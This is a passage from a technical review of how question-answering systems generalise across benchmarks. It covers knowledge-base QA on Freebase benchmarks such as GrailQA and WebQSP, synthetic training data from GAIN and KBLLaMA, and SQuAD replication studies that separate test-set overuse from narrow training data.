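| (E and E) → x → A | 47.6 | 32.9 | 27.5 | 16.8 |
| E → x → x → A | 1.5 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 22.1 |

Complex shapes are clearly harder, but RnG-KBQA also lost about 30 points on each of the simple ones, where the structure had not changed.

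The weighting applied earlier to RnG-KBQA's transfer scores can also estimate the effect of structure here. The paper contains all the inputs but not the calculation. If f is a system's F1 on GrailQA for a given shape, and w is that shape's share of the GrailQA++ questions with one of the six shapes above, then

expected F1 = Σ w × f

with the sum taken over the six shapes. For RnG-KBQA this gives 64, while its actual F1 on the same questions was 42. The total fall is 44 points, from 86 to 42. The mix of shapes accounts for 22 of them and other differences for the remaining 22, so each contributes about half. For ArcaneQA, the expected F1 is 51 and the actual one 35, so structure accounts for about two thirds of its fall.

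These shares are uncertain because three of the GrailQA scores come from only 18 to 61 questions each. The questions probably provide even less evidence than their number suggests, since GrailQA has about 13 per query template on average, and 18 could come from just one or two templates. The shape E → x → A ← E matters most, because it has the fewest questions in GrailQA but makes up almost a quarter of those in the calculation. RnG-KBQA's F1 on this shape was 44.8 on GrailQA's 18 questions and 88.8 on 81 new expert questions. Using the higher score would raise the model's overall expected F1 to 74, and structure would then account for only about a quarter of the fall.

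The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Keeping GrailQA's mix of shapes and using the GrailQA++ scores instead gives RnG-KBQA an F1 of 58. Other differences then account for 28 points and the mix of shapes for only 16, about a third of the total. For ArcaneQA, structure's share falls from two thirds to a quarter. The two effects overlap because a system that already does badly on complex shapes has less room to fall when something else gets harder. This second version hardly depends on the small groups, but it reflects what would happen to simple questions more than to complex ones.

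The result also depends on the metric. With EM instead of F1, structure accounts for about two thirds of RnG-KBQA's fall in the first version of the calculation. A query with the wrong shape can still return some of the right answers, which raises F1 but not EM. On questions that link three entities directly to the answer, RnG-KBQA had an F1 of 61.2 without getting a single query right.

Results on an earlier version of the benchmark show the same effect in another system. *Designing harder benchmarks for evaluating zero-shot generalizability in Question Answering*, by Dutt, Khosla and colleagues, used 1,000 expert questions, none of which needed a function such as counting. It also tested Ranking, which can only produce chains of one or two relations. Ranking's EM on E → A ← E was therefore zero, but its F1 was 73.7, slightly above ArcaneQA's 72.6. If a system is asked for white teas from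 Fujian but lists every white tea, it may still be mostly right when there are few white teas.

### The new questions and the old ones

Doing the calculation separately for each source removes much more of the uncertainty. The table again covers only the six shapes found in GrailQA.

| Questions from | RnG-KBQA, expected F1 | RnG-KBQA, actual F1 | ArcaneQA, expected F1 | ArcaneQA, actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
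| New expert questions | 61 | 72 | 48 | 50 |
| GraphQuestions | 78 | 62 | 69 | 45 |
| WebQSP | 77 | 26 | 67 | 29 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 54 | 28 | 38 | 27 |

Both systems did at least as well on the new questions as the mix of question shapes predicts, but they scored 11 to 51 points below that prediction on the other three sources. The half of RnG-KBQA's drop that structure does not explain therefore comes entirely from the older benchmarks.

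The simple shapes provide a check that doesn't depend on GrailQA's small groups. On the new questions with these shapes, RnG-KBQA's F1 was 90, compared with an expected 86. ArcaneQA's was 66, compared with an expected 76, so part of its drop had causes other than structure. On one-relation questions, RnG-KBQA scored 91.2 on the new questions and 36.7 on those from WebQSP. All of these questions have the same shape and at least one unseen schema item, so neither shape nor the presence of unseen items can explain that gap.

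The new questions resemble GrailQA's in several ways. A program generated their queries, the queries follow GrailQA's conventions, and the annotators worded the questions explicitly. The comparison shows that a question's source matters a great deal, but not which of these features is responsible.

Functions (counts, comparisons and superlatives) are not the main reason for the drop in scores either, although they are not part of the question shapes. On questions without them, RnG-KBQA's F1 still fell from 90.9 on GrailQA to 40.9 on GrailQA++, and ArcaneQA's fell from 83.2 to 34.7.

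### Each system favours certain shapes

Dutt and colleagues also compared the shape of each predicted query with that of the correct query. RnG-KBQA returned a chain of three relations for only 0.8% of the questions that needed one. For 55% of these questions it returned a single relation, and for 44% a chain of two. This happens because Ye and colleagues limited its list of candidates to queries with at most two relations, and only the rewriting model can exceed that limit.

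ArcaneQA builds queries step by step and has no such limit. It returned a chain of three relations for 42% of the questions that needed that chain, but also for 8.5% of those that needed a single relation. It was weaker than RnG-KBQA at combining entities. When the correct shape was E → A ← E, ArcaneQA found it in 21% of cases and RnG-KBQA in 50%. When it was (E and E) → x → A, they found it in 7% and 33%, respectively.

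A benchmark's mix of question structures can therefore change which system scores higher. GrailQA has so few complex questions that RnG-KBQA's trouble with long chains and ArcaneQA's trouble with questions containing several entities barely affect their overall scores.

However, a model can predict the right shape and still miss the exact match (EM). RnG-KBQA returned a single relation for 96% of the one-relation questions in GrailQA++, but its EM on them was 53.2. In most of the failures, it must have chosen the wrong relation or class within the right shape.

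### The regression on wording and unseen items

To look for other causes, Dutt and colleagues ran a linear regression on the individual questions from GrailQA and GrailQA++. It estimates how F1 changes with one property of a question when the others in the model stay the same. The model included the number of unseen schema items and six properties of the wording.

Across all the questions, F1 was about 3.5 points lower for each additional unseen item and 2.6 points higher for each additional common noun. It was also lower for questions that were easier to read and for those that an automatic measure rated as more coherent. Grammaticality and length had no significant effect. These results fit the idea that the systems rely on explicit, somewhat unnatural wording.

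The size of the effects matters as much as their direction, so the next table shows each coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average WebQSP question and the average GrailQA question. This calculation is not in the paper either.

| Property | Change in F1 per unit, in points | WebQSP average minus GrailQA average | Implied difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | +2.6 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
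| Readability | −0.2 | +16.5 | −3.3 |
| Words | +0.2 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Coherence | −6.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Unseen schema items | −3.5 | −0.5 | +1.8 |

The other two properties have almost the same average in both benchmarks. Altogether, the regression predicts an F1 about 9 points lower on WebQSP. The actual difference was 60 points for RnG-KBQA and 53 for ArcaneQA. The mix of shapes explains another 9 to 15 points, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained. The measured properties may be poor measures of what makes WebQSP's wording difficult, or much of the difficulty may come from something else, such as labelling conventions.

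The regression also leaves out the shape of the query and the benchmark each question came from. GrailQA questions have more common nouns and higher scores than WebQSP questions, so pooling the two can make nouns look helpful even if something else about GrailQA is responsible. Dutt and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis within each benchmark. More nouns were associated with higher scores in GrailQA and ComplexWebQuestions, but had no significant effect in GraphQuestions, WebQSP or the new expert questions. The estimate was slightly negative in WebQSP, the benchmark whose low scores explicitness is most needed to explain. Coherence was the only property with a significant effect in every benchmark, but GrailQA and WebQSP are almost equally coherent on average, so coherence cannot explain the gap between their scores.

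The doubtful noun count for ComplexWebQuestions further weakens the explicitness account. The regression's noun term would put the dataset's predicted score about 5 points below GrailQA's if the average is 2.6, as Khosla and colleagues reported, but 1 or 2 points above it if the average is 5.3, as the later paper reported.

Even a regression with reliable counts and more controls would show only that a property correlates with low scores. Linjordet and Balog's rewording experiment is better evidence that wording causes errors, because they changed the sentence and kept the query. More natural versions lowered F1 by about 9 points, which agrees with the direction of the readability and coherence results.

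### Later tests of unfamiliar shapes

Every GrailQA++ question contains an unseen schema item, so the benchmark can't be used to test how a system handles an unfamiliar shape made of familiar relations. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) adopts the same definition of shape for GTSQA, a Wikidata benchmark that separates unfamiliar shapes from unfamiliar relations. A language model wrote GTSQA's questions, and a program checked them by running their queries. Of the 1,622 test questions, 47.3% have a shape absent from the training data and 37.2% need an unseen relation.

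RoG and SubgraphRAG had trouble with different kinds of novelty. RoG, which predicts sequences of relations leading from each entity, had difficulty with unseen relations. SubgraphRAG, which scores all the facts around the named entities at once, handled unseen relations well but did worse than RoG on most unseen shapes. It had particular difficulty when two paths meet before the last relation, as in (E and E) → x → A. With the same language model reading the retrieved facts, SubgraphRAG found a correct answer for 78% of all questions and RoG for 67%, so the overall scores alone don't show RoG's advantage on most unseen shapes.

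Cattaneo and colleagues warn that shape is an incomplete measure of difficulty because it ignores how ambiguous a relation is and how many facts surround an entity. Shape can also overstate difficulty, since in about a quarter of GTSQA's training questions the answer stays the same if one or more of the named entities is ignored. Cattaneo and colleagues kept such questions out of the test set, but Dutt and colleagues do not describe doing the same for GrailQA++.

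Training on more varied question shapes seems to help. In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explore Freebase one step at a time, using ComplexWebQuestions and 15,000 synthetic examples, which included chains of two to five relations and pairs of entities that lead to the same answer. The model reached an F1 of 84.4 on GrailQA without training on it, but only 60.8 on a separate test of shapes missing from the synthetic examples. Without the synthetic examples, the scores fell to 78.0 and 52.4. Removing them also reduced the amount of training data, so variety may not be the only reason for the gain.

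## Adding training data: synthetic questions and pretraining on other benchmarks

Training on several existing benchmarks at once barely helped the systems Han and colleagues tested. But those benchmarks cover only part of Freebase, because people had to write or reword every question. A program can sample queries from the whole KB, and a language model can turn them into questions at little cost. If systems transfer badly because their training data is too narrow, these synthetic questions should help them transfer much better.

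### GAIN: sampling questions from all of Freebase

Shu and Yu tested the idea with a method called GAIN, which has four steps:

1. A program samples queries and single facts from any part of Freebase, including domains that no benchmark covers. It runs each query and discards those that return nothing.
2. The language model T5 learns to turn queries and facts into questions, using existing benchmarks as examples.
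3. The trained T5 writes a question for each sampled query or fact.
4. A question-answering system trains on these pairs before its fine-tuning on a benchmark.

The sampled queries produced 127,329 questions and the single facts another 162,557. The queries use 12,942 relations, compared with 3,720 in GrailQA and 661 in WebQSP.

GAIN only supplies data, so Shu and Yu combined it with TIARA, a 2022 system. TIARA retrieves entities, relations, classes and sample queries that might fit a question, and a second T5 model uses them to write the final query. The table shows F1 for TIARA alone, TIARA with GAIN, and TIARA with GAIN using a larger T5, with 3 billion parameters, to write the query.

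| Tested on | Benchmark's own training questions used? | TIARA | With GAIN | With GAIN and larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | Yes | 78.5 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| GraphQuestions | Yes | 41.2 | 49.5 | 53.0 |
| WebQSP | No, only GrailQA's | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.8 |
| WebQSP, gold entities | No, only GrailQA's | 33.5 | 33.9 | 34.5 |

GraphQuestions gained the most and has the least suitable training data. It has only 2,381 training questions, and 98% of its test questions need a relation or class that doesn't appear in the training questions. With GAIN, TIARA's top ten retrieved relations there included 74.3% of the needed ones, up from 67.1%. On GrailQA, where TIARA already found 92.0%, the share rose by one point.

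The same pattern appears in the version of SimpleQuestions that Wu and colleagues reshuffled to include many unfamiliar relations. Shu and Yu trained BERT to rank candidate relations for its questions. Adding GAIN raised accuracy from 81.5% to 89.1% on relations absent from the benchmark's training data, and from 85.8% to 87.8% on the others.

GAIN samples from the whole KB, so its synthetic questions probably cover many of the relations that the benchmarks hold out. Questions about those relations are no longer zero-shot for a system trained on the synthetic data. This training is legitimate, since developers know the KB's relations in advance, but the resulting gains show that the system has seen more relations, not necessarily that it handles unseen ones better.

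### Why WebQSP hardly moved

On WebQSP, GAIN and the larger model together added 1.3 points. Pangu, the best system fine-tuned on WebQSP at the time, had an F1 of 79.6, about 50 points higher. This gap is not strictly a target drop, because Pangu is a different system. But better entity linking cannot explain the gap, because Pangu used TIARA's entity links. Gold entities added only about 5 points to TIARA's score.

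TIARA also did worse on WebQSP than Ranking, an older system. Ranking, trained on GrailQA and given gold entities, scored 43.0, which is 8.5 points more than the best version of TIARA with gold entities. On GrailQA, TIARA is 20 points ahead of Ranking even without GAIN. RnG-KBQA also leads Ranking on GrailQA but not on WebQSP.

Missing relations probably don't explain the lack of progress. Shu and Yu don't report how many of WebQSP's relations occur in the synthetic questions, but with 12,942 relations sampled, most of WebQSP's are probably included. If so, the system was trained on the right relations and still could not recognize them in WebQSP's questions.

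The wording of the synthetic questions is a better candidate. T5 learned to write questions from existing benchmarks, which Shu and Yu acknowledge influences its style. It wrote "which beer has an original gravity less than or equal to 1.067?" and "how many professions does jackie chan have?". Both repeat the name of the relation, as questions written from a query tend to do. Shu and Yu also measured how closely each benchmark's questions match the names of the relations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.78 for the reshuffled SimpleQuestions, 0.47 for GrailQA, 0.39 for GraphQuestions and 0.30 for WebQSP. Training on more questions that repeat the relation's name is of limited use for a benchmark whose questions often leave it out.

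Another obstacle, according to Shu and Yu, is that GrailQA's query notation cannot express every question in WebQSP. GAIN writes its queries in the same notation, so sampling more of them would not supply the missing kinds of question. Shu and Yu do not say how many questions this affects. They also did not try keeping the sampled queries, rewording the questions to resemble web searches and retraining, which could separate the effect of style from that of notation.

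### Measuring consistency across rewordings

Shu and Yu also wanted to know whether more data makes a system less dependent on particular phrasings. In symbols, their average standard deviation of F1 within groups of paraphrases is:

spread = (1/n) Σᵢ √[ (1/m) Σⱼ (F1ᵢⱼ − mean F1ᵢ)² ]

Here n is the number of groups, m the number of questions in a group, and F1ᵢⱼ the score on question j of group i.

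GraphQuestions, for example, has these three wordings of one query:

- "how many works did fresh air review?"
- "fresh air has reviewed how many different works?"
- "what is the total amount of works reviewed by fresh air?"

Suppose a system gets the first two right and the third wrong, so its scores are 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 2/3, and the squared differences from it are 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9. Their average is 2/9, whose square root is about 0.47.

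With GAIN and the larger model, the spread on GrailQA's validation set fell from 0.066 to 0.058, and the mean F1 rose from 81.9 to 83.8. On GraphQuestions, the mean F1 also rose, from 41.2 to 53.0, but the spread grew from 0.157 to 0.200. Shu and Yu suggest that the improvement may come from greater sensitivity to specific phrases rather than a deeper understanding of language.

But the spread can also grow because a system is improving. If a system that used to miss all three wordings of a question now gets one right, its spread rises from zero to 0.47. When each answer is either right or wrong, a group's spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its questions answered correctly, so it is largest when half are right. A weak system's spread will therefore often rise at first as it improves, and GraphQuestions scores of 41 to 53 are consistent with that. With GrailQA scores above 80,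 more groups are almost completely solved, and further progress on those reduces the spread.

Shu and Yu describe a more direct test: whether a system can answer rewordings of questions it has already answered correctly. Their measure doesn't isolate this ability, because it also includes groups of questions in which the system got nothing right. The results do show that, even with the extra data, the system answered many GraphQuestions queries correctly only for some wordings or entities.

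### Pretraining on a different knowledge base

Results are much better when the system is also fine-tuned on the target benchmark. Ravishankar and colleagues designed STaG-QA to reuse what it learned from one KB on another. It first writes a sketch of the query, with a blank for each entity and ordinary words for each relation. For "The films directed by John Krasinski are in which language?", the sketch is a query for the language of something whose director is left blank. The system then fills in the entity, replaces the words with the KB's own relations and runs the candidate queries until one returns an answer. Only this second stage depends on a particular KB. The relation is called "director" in DBpedia and "directed by" in MetaQA's film KB, and BERT can recognize the two as similar.

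Ravishankar and colleagues trained the system on the Wikidata version of LC-QuAD 2.0, which has about 30,000 questions, and then fine-tuned it on MetaQA's two-relation film questions. After fine-tuning on 100 of these, its top answer was correct almost 100% of the time. Without the pretraining, it needed about 1,000 film questions to do as well.

Without any film questions, the pretrained system got 18% right. Its F1 without fine-tuning was 8 on LC-QuAD 1.0, the DBpedia benchmark. That is low even though the questions in both versions of LC-QuAD are based on templates, which should have made transfer between them easier.

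The tenfold saving on MetaQA may not carry over to a large KB either. MetaQA has only nine relations, so 100 questions can include several examples of each. Pretraining also helped on LC-QuAD 1.0, but Ravishankar and colleagues note that both versions kept improving with more data. The method also assumes that two KBs store a fact in the same structure. Ravishankar and colleagues leave to future work the case where one KB uses a single link and the other goes through an intermediate node.

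### KBLLaMA: generated questions on old and new knowledge bases

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *KBLLaMA*, went further and dropped the retrieval of candidate relations. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write a query directly from the question, so it has to remember the names of relations. Its training data consisted of 300,000 examples from GrailQA, WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and the Wikidata benchmark KQA Pro, plus 200,000 generated ones. (The four benchmarks have only about 222,000 questions between them, test questions included, so the larger figure must contain repeats or variants.)

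A program built queries covering every relation, plus a varied set of longer queries. GPT-3.5 turned each query into a question, using sample questions from existing benchmarks as a guide. It then checked whether the query's answers fitted the question and scored from 1 to 10 how likely a user was to ask it. Zhang and colleagues discarded questions that failed the check or scored below 3. This removes questions like "Who has the same gender with Obama's daughter?", which a program can easily generate but few people would ask.

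The table shows F1 with and without training on the generated questions. Both versions trained on the training questions of all four benchmarks, so none of these scores measure transfer.

| Tested on | Benchmarks only | Benchmarks and generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| WebQSP | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| KQA Pro | 92.1 | 94.0 |

On GrailQA's zero-shot questions, F1 rose from 39.0 to 85.0. As with GAIN, these questions were no longer zero-shot, because the generated data included every relation. But F1 also rose by 31 points on i.i.d. questions, whose relations were in the benchmark's own training data. The model seems to have needed many more examples to recall even familiar names reliably. The GrailQA figures contain an error, since the reported overall score of 84.4 is lower than the scores for all three levels, which is impossible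 for an average.

KBLLaMA writes queries in a version of GrailQA's notation and still reaches 82.3 on WebQSP. The notation's limits can therefore lower a system's WebQSP score by at most about 18 points, and probably much less, so they cannot explain most of TIARA's 50-point gap.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted the model to three smaller KBs, about films, biochemistry and academic publications. They generated about 100 training questions for each relation and used none from the benchmarks they tested on. The scores were still good, with F1 between 96.1 and 98.7 on the film questions, 91.6 on biochemistry and 86.2 on academic publications.

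However, these results come from easier conditions than transfer to WebQSP. In a small KB, 100 questions per relation can cover a large part of what anyone might ask. At that rate, Freebase Commons would require over 600,000 questions, not counting those that combine relations. Zhang and colleagues also built the academic test themselves from 100 question patterns.

Wording limits how useful generated data can be. The best scores came when GPT-3.5 saw 20 sample questions before writing each new one. Without samples, F1 fell from 97.2 to 70.8 on film questions with three relations and from 91.6 to 85.0 on biochemistry. Both versions used the same method of building queries, so the difference comes mainly from how GPT-3.5 worded the questions. The samples may have made the questions more accurate as well as more natural.

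### Examples written for each question

GAIN and KBLLaMA prepare their synthetic data in advance, while *TARGA* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) generates examples after the question arrives. It finds the entities in the question and the 20 relations whose names best match it. It combines them into queries that return an answer, extends these step by step, and puts the most relevant ones into words. A language model is then given ten of these queries, each paired with its wording, and writes a query for the actual question. The model needs no fine-tuning or labelled questions.

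With a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave an F1 of 69.0 on GrailQA and 50.6 on GraphQuestions. The best fine-tuned systems in the comparison scored 86.1 and 62.7, with the GraphQuestions system using gold entities.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version that could draw half its examples from GrailQA's training set. This helped almost only on i.i.d. questions, which resemble the training questions, where F1 rose from 68.4 to 80.8. F1 rose by 1.4 points on compositional questions and did not improve on zero-shot questions (71.7 without the training set, 71.6 with it). Huang and colleagues report no separate score for WebQSP, where matching relation names to the question should be hardest.

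### A high WebQSP score without WebQSP training

By 2026, GraphWalker had outscored a fine-tuned language model on WebQSP without training on that dataset, which GAIN could not do. Xu and colleagues trained GraphWalker on ComplexWebQuestions and synthetic examples, and it reached an F1 of 88.6. *GAPD* lists 83.4 for the fine-tuned model, KBQA-R1. GraphWalker was given gold entities, which somewhat inflates its score.

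Xu and colleagues' other results indicate where the improvement came from:

| GraphWalker's training | F1 on WebQSP |
|---|---|
| None (same language model and tools) | 66.1 |
| ComplexWebQuestions only | 82.5 |
| Synthetic examples, then ComplexWebQuestions | 88.6 |

The untrained language model already scored more than twice as high as TIARA with GAIN. ComplexWebQuestions added 16.4 points, and the synthetic examples another 6.1. When Xu and colleagues left in the synthetic questions their quality filter would have removed, the share of correct answers on WebQSP fell from 82.0% to 55.6% in a version without the final stage of training. *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) also reports a gain from filtering, in a test with only 500 synthetic training pairs.

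ComplexWebQuestions extends WebQSP's queries, though, so the two datasets are not independent. GraphWalker's synthetic examples also take their relations and starting entities from ComplexWebQuestions. GraphWalker therefore trained on many of the relations and conventions that WebQSP tests.

Copied questions are a smaller concern, because Xu and colleagues removed synthetic questions that closely resembled test questions, and *Follow the Path* (2025) found almost no exact matches between ComplexWebQuestions' training questions and other benchmarks' test questions. But comparing sentences would not reveal a training question that extends a WebQSP test query and rewords it. GraphWalker's F1 of 84.4 on GrailQA's zero-shot questions is better evidence of broad transfer, since GrailQA has a different origin.

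### A head start is not the same as transfer

Pretraining on another benchmark can help a system in two different ways, though studies often call both transfer. The system may learn faster or better once it trains on the target benchmark, or it may do well there without such training. Three experiments measured both. The table includes Gu and colleagues' test from GrailQA to WebQSP. Scores are F1, except for MetaQA, where they are the percentage of top answers that were correct.

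| First benchmark | Target benchmark | Trained on target only | Trained on first only | Trained on first, then target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | WebQSP | 67 | 43 | 70 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | LC-QuAD 1.0 | 51.4 | 8 | 53.6 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | MetaQA, two relations | 99.8 | 18 | 100 |

Adding the first benchmark to the target's full training set raised scores by at most 3 points, while replacing the target's training set with it lowered them by 24 to 82 points. Pretraining on the first benchmark helps most when the target has few labelled questions, as with the 100 film questions or a tenth of WebQSP's training set.

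A likely reason is that pretraining teaches what the benchmarks share, such as how to build a query and match it to a sentence. A few hundred questions from the target benchmark can then teach its wording and labelling conventions. Without those questions, the system may give the wrong answer even if it has most of the necessary skill.

Pretraining and synthetic data are therefore worthwhile for a developer who can label some of the questions that users ask. However, a good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the system already covered those questions, because the fine-tuning may have supplied exactly what was missing.

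## SQuAD: telling an overused test set from narrow training data

A system can "overfit to a benchmark" in two ways. The first is overuse of the test set, where researchers try many versions of a system on the same test questions and keep whatever scores best. Some of the changes they keep help only on those particular questions, so they raise the score without making the system better at new questions of the same kind. The second is narrow learning, where the system becomes good at the benchmark's kind of question, including new ones, but does badly on questions from elsewhere.

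A low score on another benchmark could mean that the original test set was overused or that the training data was narrow. A new test set built the same way as the original can distinguish between these explanations, because overuse should lower the score on it, while narrow training data should not. The clearest experiment of this kind comes from reading comprehension, where a system answers a question about a passage by picking out words from it.

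### Splitting a drop into three parts

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, divide the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D everything its recipe could have produced, with S′ and D′ the same for the new test set. In terms of scores, their formula is:

score(S) − score(S′) = [score(S) − score(D)] + [score(D) − score(D′)] + [score(D′) − score(S′)]

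The first bracket is the effect of overuse, the second is the effect of changing the kind of question, and the third is chance in drawing the new sample. Suppose a system falls from 90 on its own benchmark to 70 on another. The 20-point drop could be any mixture of overuse and the change in questions. If the system scores 89 on a new test set built the same way as the original, the effect of changing the questions should be close to zero, and overuse probably accounts for only about one point.

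### Four new test sets for SQuAD

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, dates from 2016. Crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the answers in the text. By 2020, after years of competition on a public leaderboard, the best systems had an F1 more than 40 points above the first baseline. F1 here is computed over words instead of answer sets, so "Charles III" gets 0.8 if the reference answer is "King Charles III".

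Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the same list used for SQuAD, using their versions from around June 2016, and closely followed the original instructions and procedure. They then repeated the process with New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They ran over 100 systems from the leaderboard as submitted. As a control, the researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

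| Source of the new passages | Average drop in F1, systems | Drop in F1, people | Points gained per point on SQuAD | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The last two columns describe a straight line fitted to the systems' old and new scores. An R² of 1 would mean the old score predicts the new one perfectly.

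The Wikipedia row shows almost no sign of overuse. Later systems' gains carried over to the new questions, whereas the line would have flattened at the top if those gains had come from adapting to years of test results. The best systems lost slightly more than the weak ones (2.7 points for XLNet, the leader, and 0.7 for a version of the older BiDAF). But people also lost 2.7 points, so the new questions may be a little harder or have less reliable answers.

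Miller and colleagues also compared systems' scores on SQuAD's hidden test set with their scores on its development set, which has public answers and which developers use constantly. The scores matched closely, except for three systems whose developers had trained them directly on the development set. The comparison could detect severe misuse.

On Reddit and Amazon, the systems' scores fell far more than people's did. These are source drops; target drops can't be calculated because the new sources have no training sets. The human scores partly compensate for this by showing that the questions had not become much harder to answer. Miller and colleagues then reweighted the SQuAD results by answer type, sentence structure and kind of reasoning, much as one can reweight GrailQA results by question structure. None of these factors explained more than a small fraction of the drops, so it remains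 unclear what makes a product review difficult for a SQuAD-trained system.

Systems that scored higher on SQuAD still scored higher on Amazon reviews. BiDAF fell from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on the reviews, while a large version of BERT fell from 92.7 to 80.8. But the line describes the systems as a group and can be inaccurate for an individual system. XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times questions, where BERT lost about 2.

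### From one reading benchmark to another

Benchmarks usually differ in more than their passages. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on five reading benchmarks and tested each version on all five. The questions in TriviaQA come from trivia enthusiasts, those in Natural Questions from Google searches, and those in QuAC from conversations. For NewsQA, crowd workers wrote questions from the headline and summary of a news article. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. The scores are F1.

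| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The version trained for each test did best on it, and training on another benchmark's data instead lowered the score by 25 points on average. Individual source drops are again misleading. The version trained on SQuAD scored 55.4 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD (the source drop), but only 13.1 points lower on QuAC than the version trained for it (the target drop). The source drop is larger because QuAC is hard for every version with the preceding conversation removed, since many of its questions depend on it. Overuse of the tests is unlikely to explain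 the drops, since Sen and Saffari used BERT's default settings and did not tune each version on its test.

In one experiment, they negated the test questions, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often a system still gave the original answer. The version trained on SQuAD did so less than 3% of the time, and the versions trained on other datasets did so between 48% and 94% of the time. The SQuAD version could have learned only to refuse whenever it saw "n't", without understanding negation, because 85% of SQuAD's training questions containing those letters have no answer in the passage. A new test set made the same way would probably contain the same pattern, so this habit would score well there too.

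Testing on another benchmark can also fail to reveal such habits. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked SQuAD-trained systems by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. They compared this ranking with the systems' ranking by score on other benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions, 0.81 for TriviaQA and only 0.09 for Natural Questions. One reason is that benchmarks share shortcuts. A system trained on TriviaQA relied on these shortcuts almost five times as heavily as one trained on SQuAD.

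### Training on several reading benchmarks

*MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) reports a larger transfer experiment with ten datasets. Even with the best choice of other training data, BERT's exact-match score (the share of answers that match the reference answer word for word) was on average 31.5% lower than after training on the target dataset.

The size of the loss depended on what the datasets had in common. Training on SearchQA, which pairs trivia questions with search results, gave a score of 53.2 on TriviaQA questions with passages from Google results, compared with 60.7 from training on that dataset itself. On WikiHop, whose "questions" are bare pairs of an entity and a relation, the best score from training on another dataset was 12.6, compared with 52.9 from training on WikiHop. Talmor and Berant could also measure the effect of the passages separately, because they had several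 sets of passages for the TriviaQA questions. Training with Wikipedia passages instead of Google results lowered the score on the Google version by 12.3 points, although the questions came from the same collection.

Joint training helped much more than it had on the Freebase benchmarks, where it slightly lowered scores on WebQSP. Talmor and Berant trained a large BERT on 75,000 examples from each of five datasets. Without further fine-tuning, it beat versions trained only on the target by 1.5 to 2.7 points on four of the five datasets:

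| Exact match | Target dataset only | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 51.5 | 53.9 |
| SearchQA | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| TriviaQA (Bing results) | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| HotpotQA | 27.9 | 30.6 |

The equal shares may have helped, since WebQSP was only a small part of the joint Freebase data. Reading benchmarks also have fewer conflicting labelling conventions, because the answer is just a piece of text.

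More training data helped less on datasets left out of training. Increasing the joint training set from 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised scores on five such datasets by 26% on average, but most of that average comes from DROP, where the score rose from 6.3 to 11.3. The other four gained between 1 and 5 points.

Two of the ten datasets contain questions written for Freebase, with web search results as passages. On one of them, a set of Google suggestions with only 1,300 training questions, BERT scored 35.4 after training on trivia and 30.8 after training on the dataset's own questions. The other, ComplexWebQuestions, showed the more usual pattern, with a score of 27.1 from its own training data and 19.7 from the best other single dataset. So transfer to questions written for a knowledge base can succeed, at least when the system can answer from text and the dataset's own training set is very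 small.

### Why the order of systems may or may not survive

SQuAD scores predicted the order of systems on Amazon reviews fairly well, but RnG-KBQA's lead over Ranking on GrailQA disappeared on WebQSP. This may be because Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the passages, while WebQSP differs from GrailQA in wording, relations and labelling conventions.

That cannot be the whole explanation. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, most of which were built in quite different ways. Among fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score still predicted the average score on the other datasets. The exceptions were mainly models that were only prompted, with few or no examples. The best model given examples in its prompt scored over 10 points lower on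 SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model, but about the same on the other datasets.

The order therefore seems to hold among systems that depend on their training benchmark to a similar degree. Most fine-tuned reading systems learn to predict the same simple output, the start and end of an answer. RnG-KBQA and Ranking differ more from each other, because only RnG-KBQA has a rewriting step. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested it on those two systems.

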